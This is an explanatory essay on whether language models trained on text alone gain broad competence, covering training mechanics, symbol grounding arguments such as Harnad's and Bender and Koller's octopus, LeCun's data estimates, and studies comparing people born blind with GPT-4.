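# Whether language models gain broad competence from text alone, and whether that is general intelligence

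## The question, and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values, so at first the network produces gibberish. Developers then train it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, after which it can summarise documents, write working programs and converse on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use networks of this kind.

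Some people see in that change the very thing that "general intelligence" refers to. Loosely, general intelligence is broad and flexible ability across many kinds of task, though definitions differ on whether it also takes learning, efficiency, action or autonomy. The case for counting language models as an instance runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence is a system that starts with limited abilities and gains rich competence by exploring its environment.
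2. A language model starts with almost no linguistic ability and gains a great deal through training.
3. Text is the model's environment, and training is how the model explores it.
4. So a language model is a general intelligence.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 is a definition. If step 1 just describes how general intelligences usually develop, other things could develop the same way and end up narrow. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's board-game program, began with random moves and became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. It explored its environment far more literally than a network trained on a fixed body of text does, and nobody calls it a general intelligence. So "rich" in step 1 has to mean broad, and step 2 has to show breadth as well as growth.

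The idea that a machine could start with little built in and learn from experience is as old as the field. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing machines by typed conversation, thought it more practical to program a child's mind and educate it than to program an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook: "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Two years earlier, he had described networks with largely random wiring that training would organise.

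### Four points of dispute

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) write in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that before training, language models "know nothing of pragmatic inference", the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Untrained models also show little systematicity, the ability that lets someone who understands "Mary loves John" understand "John loves Mary" too. Both abilities emerge with exposure to language. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, has no built-in grammar and can also learn to classify images.

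A language model has structure before training begins, and people have put a great deal of work into designing networks that can learn. *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) argues that no abilities come purely from exposure to text, if "purely" means without the right underlying architecture. This is true, but it does the argument little harm, because the argument requires a model that starts with little knowledge and allows for one that is well built for learning. A newborn's brain also has structure, and Turing expected something similar of his child machine. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

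A harder question is whether the network gains competence or only a store of answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose makers had written down in advance a good reply to anything a questioner might ask. It would pass for an adult human, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) take as their null hypothesis that language models are Blockheads. The hypothesis has some support, since deep networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to learn. But they conclude that language models blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce new things. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, adds that pure copying works only where the prompt and the reply appear together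 in the training text, and no body of text is large enough to cover everything that people ask.

That rules out the extreme case, but the training data may still have included the questions from any particular test. This is called contamination, and it is a concern for test scores in this field.

The word "exploring" ordinarily means choosing actions partly to find out what they lead to, but in the main stage of training, a model's guesses do not change the text it is given. Turing can be cited on either side here. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, which fits the training of a network well enough, and he thought a machine could do without legs and perhaps without eyes. But his evidence was the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and he concluded from her case that teacher and pupil must communicate in both directions, which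 does not happen when a network only receives text.

The best-known critic of text as an environment is Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of system at his startup AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on a recent interview, gives his estimates of how much data a model and a child receive. Nearly all the public text on the internet is 20 to 30 trillion word-sized pieces of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, receiving about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and infers that training on text alone will never give human-level AI.

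The calculation counts bytes, and Rothschild regards the small size of text as its great advantage. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Language leaves out most of the detail and keeps what people care about, which makes inference from it tractable for a computer. Volume alone therefore does not determine whether text is rich enough. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) raises a more specific doubt about action. It says that text prediction may give a network an implicit picture of situations and of what actions lead to, but does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long chains of events.

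A reader who accepts growth, exploration and a rich environment may still doubt that the result is general. Rothschild defends a modest version of the claim. He argues that language models make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the subjects that people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other agents' goals, and that AI systems without extensive language training do not. He explicitly does not call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* requires a system to be at least as versatile and as able in its thinking as a well-educated adult. A model could meet Rothschild's standard but not this one, so two people could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is general.

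### Predicting the next token

Before a language model is trained on text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments. Millière and Buckner give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokeniser splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokeniser kept 940 whole but split 941 into 9 and 41. This inconsistency helps explain why early models struggled with arithmetic on long numbers.

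Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the network assigns each token a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", a trained model assigns nearly all the probability to "dog". A mechanism called self-attention lets the network weigh earlier tokens by their relevance, so it can, for instance, connect the word "it" with the noun it stands for.

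During training the true next token is known, because it stands in the text. The loss measures how badly the model did, and it depends only on the probability p that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln p

A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model starts. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30; at 0.20 it is 1.61. Doubling the probability always lowers the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, even when the probability only rises from one in a million to two in a million. The loss would be zero if the model were certain of the right token, but the average over a real text stays above zero because writers can continue most sentences in more than one way.

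Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2. With a step size (or learning rate) of 0.01, the program subtracts 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 from the weight, and the loss should fall by about 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, from 2.30 to 2.26. This raises the probability of the right token from 0.10 to about 0.104. Each step achieves very little, but the program adjusts all the weights at once, averaging over many passages of text, and repeats this a great many times. Millière and Buckner give the scale of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of text.

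No one specifies what the network should learn in order to predict the next token. Lupyan and colleagues point out that predicting "morning" after "Good" takes little more than a record of which words follow which. Other tokens are harder to predict. A system can reliably predict the last number in a worked sum only if it has memorized that sum or can do it, and the name of the culprit near the end of a crime story may depend on details from many pages before. People who think prediction leads to broad competence rely on such cases. They argue that once a model has learned the simple regularities, it can lower the loss further only by learning the processes that produced the text.

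The average loss is a poor measure of any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives these answers rises from 0.10 to nearly 1. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has dropped by only 2.30/10,000, or 0.00023, which a researcher watching only the loss curve would miss.

### Stages of training, checkpoints and probes

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network makes predictions of this kind over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. To make the model into an assistant, developers train it further on a comparatively small set of example responses. Lupyan and colleagues note that this further training works only because a large base model is already in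 place.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model tries an answer or an action, a person or a program scores it, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more probable. At this stage the model's own behaviour determines what it learns from, but each attempt may provide little information. Turing observed that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can take in no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, and he wanted to use other channels as well. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working and learns only whether the final answer was right receives one correction, compared with 5,000 from the same amount of pretraining text.

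Researchers can use two tools to study how abilities arise. The first is the checkpoint, a copy of the model that developers save at intervals during training. A researcher can give each checkpoint the same test to see when an ability appears and what came before it. The second is the probe, which addresses a difficulty Turing foresaw, that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. A probe is a small model that learns to estimate a chosen quantity from those numbers. For example, to find out whether a network represents where cities are, a researcher could feed it the names of 1,000 cities, record the activity for each, and fit a formula, which can be as simple as a weighted sum, to estimate latitude from the activity.

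Such a formula can fit the latitudes even when the lists contain no information about them. If each list contains 4,000 numbers, the probe has more adjustable weights than there are cities and could fit random latitudes. Researchers therefore fit it on some of the cities and test it on the rest, and they may run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. If the probe predicts the latitudes of the new cities, the network's activity contains information about latitude. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers alter the activity and check whether the output changes to match.

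### Why text-only models matter

The leading models of 2026 are poor evidence of what text alone can teach, because their developers no longer train them on text alone. Google's recent Gemini models also take in images, sound and video, and Google DeepMind (2026) lists audio, video, images and text as the training data for Gemini Omni Flash, which generates video. Developers also train models in interactive settings, where the model runs code or operates other software and learns from the outcome. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that training on records of actions and their results can improve a language model's predictions of what an action will do.

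Training on images and sound as well as text makes it harder to tell what a model learned from text alone. In August 2024 Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. It replied that the table would tilt and that gravity would draw the roll towards the lower side. The transcript is labelled GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had trained on text, images and sound. The answer is consistent with Rothschild's thesis, which concerns systems with extensive language training, whatever else they were trained on, but it cannot show that text was enough. Showing that would require a text-only model, one trained without images, sound or physical interaction. Many such models are older or smaller than the ones now in wide use.

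## Arguments about what text alone can teach

People argued about what a machine could learn from text long before anyone had trained a large model on it. The main objection is that a system given only words has no way to learn what they are about. How much this matters depends on whether a system needs to know what words are about to use them well.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

The standard version of the objection comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, was writing about the AI of his time, in which programs stored knowledge as strings of symbols and rearranged them by explicit rules. His argument runs as follows:

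1. A symbol system handles its symbols by their shape alone. Nothing in its rules depends on what "horse" stands for.
2. People can interpret the symbols as being about horses, but the interpretation comes from the people, as it does with a printed book.
3. Explaining a symbol by means of other symbols only produces more symbols to explain.
4. So if the symbols are to mean anything to the system itself, some of them must connect to the world without going through other symbols.

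To illustrate the third step, Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner would go from one unknown string of characters to the next and never discover what any of them meant. Harnad thought the task would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language, though codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. A language model is in roughly the position the footnote describes.

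In Harnad's own solution, only elementary words need a direct connection to the world, which the senses provide. Other words are connected to it through definitions. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and knows the words for both, can understand "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and identify a zebra the first time they see one.

Harnad proposed neural networks as the mechanism for connecting names to things seen, and did not regard them as symbol systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore read his argument as aimed only at symbolic AI. But the third step of the argument concerns what a system learns from, so it applies just as well to a network whose only input is text. More importantly, Harnad himself limited the argument by writing that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind.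 If symbols alone can produce all the intelligent performance an AI developer wants, the developer has no reason to demand that the symbols also have meaning for the machine. Still, he suspected that ungrounded systems would perform worse, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a language model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. They argue that such a model receives only form, and that form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out this relation.

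They illustrate the last premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can only reply with praise of the kind B used to offer. Then a bear chases A, who asks for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

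The story is meant to show that the octopus does not understand and that its replies will eventually reveal this. Only the second claim is about competence. Bender and Koller typed the plea about the bear into GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2025, Lupyan and colleagues wrote that it was no longer possible to reliably distinguish text by the best models from text by people. That does not refute Bender and Koller, whose claim covers only systems trained on pure form. Reinforcement learning can add more than form, because when people score a model's answers, their scores carry some information about whether communication succeeded.

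The octopus also has much less to work with than a language model. It overhears two people who already know what a coconut is and have no reason to explain it, while a model is trained on text by cooks, botanists and engineers. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and an octopus without understanding would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that does not grasp meaning in their sense could still do more than memorise, since language models can recombine what they have learned.

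Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it, and English-learning infants learned to hear Mandarin sound distinctions from a visiting speaker but not from recordings. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, since language models do acquire grammar from passive exposure to text.

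Bender and Koller's thesis is compatible with almost any level of performance by a text-only model. They consider programs that learn to translate using separate bodies of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who uses "meaning" this way can accept that a text-only model is very capable and still deny that it understands language.

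### Meaning without contact

The most direct reply rejects their definition. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. Their example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, make them too small to see or larger than a house, or sell and track them entirely online. They would still be stamps because of their connections with letters, payment and delivery. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has learned part of what a stamp is. Much the same seems true of "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which nobody learns by pointing.

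It is less clear how much a model has to learn before this reply applies to it. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that distances between words inside neural networks match people's judgments of similarity. Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role theory has traditionally required more, including sensitivity to which statements follow from which. A model could represent "all" and "some" as similar words without being able to infer from "all dogs bark" that no dog is silent. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and denies meaning even to a model's use of "and", the sort of word the theory suits best, because a few rules of inference seem to define it completely.

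Another reply is that words must refer to things, but not every speaker needs personal contact with those things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano without having encountered either, because they belong to a community in which those names have a history of use. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from the same community, whose writings they learn from. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise conclude that a language model can meet the conditions for reference without a body.

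Reference of this kind requires little knowledge, though. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other members of the community can tell them apart. A model could refer to elms in the same way and, like that person, be no help in finding one. So if the argument succeeds, it refutes the claim that models' words refer to nothing, but it does not settle whether models are competent.

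*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the language technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's position that the way to settle the matter is to examine the models' internal representations.

### Whether thought requires senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers a version of the objection about thought instead of meaning. According to this version, language models do not genuinely think, because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. Chalmers mainly disputes the premise that genuine thought requires senses.

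The idea of a being that thinks about arithmetic without ever having had senses or mental images seems coherent. Such a being might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers holds that what seems coherent is possible unless some further fact rules it out. He looks for such a fact in several theories of the mind, each of which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form of concept empiricism, for example, is that some concepts, such as "red", consist partly of sensory experience. The strong form is that all concepts do, including "two". Only the strong form would rule out the being described above, and Chalmers finds the evidence for it poor. He also finds poor evidence for theories that tie all thought to the body, to movement or to the thinker's surroundings.

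Next he gives the imagined being language. Like a newspaper reader, it can begin to think about Obama once it reads that he comes from Hawaii and was US president from 2009 to 2017. It can learn history and science from what people tell it. It would only partly grasp "red", "loud" and "painful", as well as walking and dancing. Its concept of space might be purely mathematical.

Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking on tasks that words can fully describe. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also processed images usually got the same or very similar marks on standard examinations. He expects any remaining advantage from senses to disappear in sufficiently powerful models if the text-only model receives the same information in words.

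As Chalmers says, none of this is meant to prove that language models think. His arithmetician has its concepts from the start, so the example shows at most that a being without senses could think, not that it could learn to. He himself considers it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop thought. A language model starts from random weights, and imagining a finished thinker does not tell us whether training on text could produce one.

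### What a learner can work out from true statements

Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, about a programming language, is easier to make precise. Suppose a developer trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it any program's output, and then asks it to run a program. Bender and Koller argue that the model could not, because code does not contain instructions for its own interpretation. Critics pointed out that programmers also write tests, with lines asserting that some expression equals some value. Bender and Koller accept that such lines could help a model learn, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise tests.

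In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an ideal learner could learn from assertions. The learner can ask any finite number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a particular surrounding text. It chooses the expressions and the text, and the answers are always correct. From these answers, it must build a representation of each expression, such that comparing two representations shows whether the expressions are equal in any given context.

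The learner always succeeds if the language is what Merrill and colleagues call strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. The learner puts all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. To represent 2+2, it goes down the list checking whether each string equals 2+2, stops at the first that does, which is 4, and records that string's position. Starting from 3+1, it stops at the same position, so it correctly treats 2+2 and 3+1 as equal without learning what a number is.

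Most programming languages are not strongly transparent, because a variable x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that are identical except for a secret number m, which may be infinite. Every program in them checks whether some number n is less than m. Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and finds each time that the check has the same value as "True". These answers fit both a language in which m is infinite and the check always succeeds, and one in which m is 1,000,001 and the check fails for 1,000,001 and every larger n. Whenever the learner stops asking, it will be unable to distinguish some finite m from infinity, so its representations will be wrong for one of the two languages.

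This proves that assertions are sometimes not enough, but by a strict standard, which requires the learner to be right in infinitely many contexts without a single error. If n cannot exceed a million, the learner can find m in about 20 questions by halving the range of possible values each time. A person who ran the programs and watched the results would face the same difficulty as a learner with only text, because they too would have seen only finitely many results and could not rule out a larger m. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, partly because what a phrase like "the dog" refers to can depend on the situation as well as the surrounding words.

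Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, put a number on that dependence. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so a line may amount to "have chewing gum?" Suppose that in 70% of cases the missing word is "you" and in 30% it is "I". Anyone who has only the words can do no better than guess "you" and be right 70% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell write the uncertainty that the words leave as a sum:

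H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning given only the words, 0.88 bits in the example. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. If people at the table are never in doubt, the first term is zero and the context supplies all 0.88 bits, which no amount of training can extract from the words.

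Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which dropped the pronoun. They calculated that nobody could identify the pronoun from the line alone more than about 93% of the time. Copying the pronoun when it was present and guessing "I" when it was missing scored 85%. The six models they tried, all fairly small, hardly improved on that. Three of the six had been trained on images as well as text.

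However, the models saw each line without the conversation that came before it, and a person given only that line would face the same limit. A novel or a long exchange of messages describes much of its own context. So the theorem limits what anyone can recover from words without their context, and how much it limits a language model depends on how often the text includes that context.

### A map without a compass

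Much of this dispute is about how far relations between words can replace contact with the world. Suppose, as an analogy, that a learner is mapping four invented towns on flat ground and knows only the distances between them in kilometres.

| | Arden | Belton | Corley | Denby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 0 | 30 | 40 | 72.1 |
| Belton | 30 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Corley | 40 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Denby | 72.1 | 50 | 60 | 0 |

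To draw the map, put Arden at (0, 0) and Belton 30 km to its right, at (30, 0). Corley is at some point (x, y), 40 km from Arden and 50 km from Belton, so

x² + y² = 1,600

(x − 30)² + y² = 2,500

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 900 − 60x = 900, so x is 0 and y is either 40 or −40. We choose 40. The same calculation puts Denby at (60, 40) or (60, −40), but here only the first position works, because it is 60 km from Corley, as the table requires, and the second is 100 km away.

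The table determines the map's shape, but someone could rotate the whole drawing or flip it into its mirror image without changing any distance. Knowing that Belton is due east of Arden and that Corley is to the north rules out both changes. Those two facts would also be enough to orient a map of a thousand towns, because a new town's distances from Arden, Belton and Corley fix its position.

The distances correspond to relations between words, which a model can learn from the way people use them. The two extra facts are anchors, which the sceptic says text does not contain. Text does include compass bearings, coordinates and wavelengths of light, but writers explain each of these in further words. East, for example, is where the sun rises, and it is to the right of a person facing north. People in a mirror-image world would write almost exactly the same sentences, so a learner could not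 discover which side is the right by reading alone, although anyone who could see would learn it from a single labelled arrow.

The missing anchor has a limited effect on competence. A text-only model can correctly answer "right" when asked which way someone walking north from Arden should turn to head for Belton. It would go wrong only if its answer had to steer something outside the text, and one demonstration would then correct its use of every related word. Harnad's zebra example supports a similar point about vocabulary. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which each word depends on the words that define it, and examines how many words a reader must already understand to learn the rest from definitions. A smaller number would mean that a learner needs less from outside the text.

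Anchoring might even be possible without labels. Each of the four towns has a different set of distances to the others, so a person could match the table to an unlabelled aerial photograph and work out which town was which. Xie and Alanwar report a similar argument by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who holds that models can probably learn reference from raw text because the patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages, and between language and other kinds of data. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a separate pile of photographs, with nothing connecting the two, and regard it as patently unfair to ask the model how many dogs in a picture are jumping. If Søgaard is right, this example is less clear-cut than it appears, because the model might be able to match the text to the photographs if the structure of each were irregular enough.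 Matching would fail for towns at the corners of a square, which fit the photograph in several ways, and a model trained only on text has no photographs to match.

The number of missing anchors therefore depends on the subject. Arithmetic and logic may need none. Program tests supply some for code, and a community of speakers may supply them for names. For colours and pains, text can show how a word relates to other words but cannot supply the experience. Studies of people born blind and measurements of the models themselves are needed to determine how much that matters.

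Such measurements can mislead if the researcher supplies the link between the network's activity and the world. A probe that converts a network's activity into latitude is trained on cities whose latitude the researcher already knows, so the distinction between north and south may come from the probe rather than the network. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, would count such a probe as part of the measuring instrument, not the model, so the probe's success would be evidence only that the network represents the cities' positions relative to one another.

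### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun objects that text provides too little data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes, while nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 60 to 90 terabytes.

His visual estimate is reasonable as a measure of raw input. Two megabytes a second is 16 million bits a second, and Xie and Alanwar cite recordings that imply a rate of roughly 10 million, taken from the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Over 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds, the lower rate would give 72 terabytes, about as much as the text.

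Other ways of counting give very different results. Xie and Alanwar also cite an estimate that everything a person does, including speech, amounts to about 10 bits a second. At that rate, the waking hours of a child's first four years come to 72 megabytes, a millionth of the visual total. In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng estimates that a child hears about 10 million words a year, or 40 million by the age of four. LeCun's figure for text, 20 to 30 trillion word-sized pieces, is at least 500,000 times that. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 150,000 years to read it all.

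These totals are no better than the byte count as a measure of what a learner can use for thinking. The byte count is too high because most of the bits that reach the eye repeat what arrived a moment earlier. But the figure of 10 bits a second may be too low, because it describes only what people do, and they may learn from much more of what they see than they act on.

LeCun also objects to learning from text alone for a reason that does not depend on quantity. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a language model's knowledge is limited to words, so its common sense is very shallow. Writers rarely state what any reader can see. In 2026 LeCun is acting on this view as executive chairman of AMI, which he co-founded in Paris in December 2025 and which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The company is developing world models, which are internal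 representations of how things are arranged and how they change. A system can use them to predict and plan. AMI does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years, and its work has not yet shown whether learning from the physical world produces something that text cannot.

Lupyan and colleagues argue that text contains information that the senses do not provide. They describe a vocabulary as a store of abstractions that many people developed over generations, in a form compact enough for one person to learn. Their main example is exact number. Very few people could invent words for exact quantities, but children readily learn them along with the rest of their language. A learner given a detailed recording of a market, with its sheep and coins, would still have to discover the idea of "seventeen", whereas text supplies the word and countless examples of its use. They argue that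 to predict such text well, a model must reconstruct much of the structure behind it, including causes and effects that many researchers thought nobody could learn by passive observation. This might work partly because writers report what happened when they intervened, so the text includes the results of experiments that the model never performed.

Xie and Alanwar also treat language as compression but draw a less favourable conclusion. The word "car" is enough for people because speaker and listener both know what cars are like. In their view, text contains the words and the relations between them, while the senses supply what the words stand for. A text-only model has to infer what the words stand for from those relations, and it will miss some of it.

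LeCun and Lupyan could both be right, since language might be necessary but not sufficient for human-like intelligence. Lupyan and colleagues predict that AI systems trained without language will manage the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, but will struggle to reason by analogy, understand other minds and learn a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. The direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, giving the second group wordless versions of the tasks. If AMI built a system trained without language and it reasoned well by analogy, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

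Their account also affects the claim that a language model explores its environment. They say that the intelligence of language models, like human intelligence, depends on the mental work of countless people. People did the exploring when they counted sheep, tried out medicines and tested bridges, and a text-only model learns from what they wrote down. A child also learns number words from other people, but can then use them to count actual objects.

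## Studies of people who lack a sense or a language

Nobody can raise a child on text alone, so both sides cite people who lack a sense or much of their language. People born blind know colours mainly through what others say about them. Some deaf people grow up able to see but never learn a language, and some people lose most of their language after a stroke. None of them is fully comparable to a text-only model, which has language but no senses.

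### What people born blind know about appearance

A child born blind receives none of the visual data that LeCun counts and still learns to talk and reason. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and artificial networks learn so differently, uses such cases to dispute calculations like LeCun's. It argues that if the amount of sensory data were critical, blind and deaf people could not have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The essay says they often do, but cites no studies to support this.

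A blind child still has touch. Xie and Alanwar quote a 1980s estimate that touch delivers about a million bits a second, a tenth of the rate for vision. Over LeCun's 16,000 waking hours, that is 7.2 terabytes. Blind people are therefore good evidence that a human can do without visual data, but not that a human could manage with words alone.

According to *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026), blind children use "look", "see" and colour words appropriately from an early age, and their grammar develops on the same timeline as sighted children's. They know fewer words for things that people can see but never touch, such as the moon. Their parents do not seem to compensate with extra description, since recent work found no systematic difference between the language that blind and sighted children hear. John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person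 understand colour, and suggested that someone who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture. But one blind four-year-old, Kelli, knew that only the eyes can perceive colour and that a person can look without seeing.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested how detailed blind people's knowledge of animals' appearance is. They asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, they recorded whether a person had put both in the same pile. They then correlated each person's answers with the sighted group's average. A higher correlation means closer agreement, and 0 means none.

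| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Agreement of a sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row is high when sighted people label their piles in few words and choose the same words. Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest to describe. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

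Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. This does not work for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. The blind participants' answers on other tasks fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. And 55% thought sharks had scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants. The inference was correct in this case, and sight was misleading because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

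The result for colour has other possible explanations. People may rarely mention a colour even if it is easy to describe. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argue that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Smaller language models sometimes answer that bananas are green, which suggests a similar problem, because people name a colour more often when it is unusual.

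Locke offered a different explanation. He thought a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, having felt other shapes, but not its colour. On this view, a blind person who hears "polar bears are white" only connects one word with another, while "round" reminds them of something they have held. Kim and colleagues cannot rule this out, although blind adults do know that red is more like orange than like blue. If Locke was right, the blind participants may have done well on shape because they could touch things, and their success would not show that a model without touch could do the same.

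### The same questions for a text-only model

Researchers have begun to compare blind people with language models directly. A review by Wang, Bedny and colleagues draws parallels between the two to identify which aspects of the visual world can in principle be learned from language. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours was useful for only one object in each pair.

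Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of sighted people, whose own estimates correlated with one another at 0.72. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both groups. So GPT-4, which has no senses, came fairly close to blind people in how well its estimates matched those of sighted people. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from having them.

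GPT-4 and the participants may not have reached their answers in the same way. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference between the two objects in each pair, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not clearly with sighted people (0.23). The explanations are less informative. One blind participant said fairy tale books are usually for children and "colors grab a kid's attention". GPT-4 had never seen an instruction manual, but it justified its answer about them with "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A sighted writer would say the same, so the explanation is poor evidence of how the model arrived at its number.

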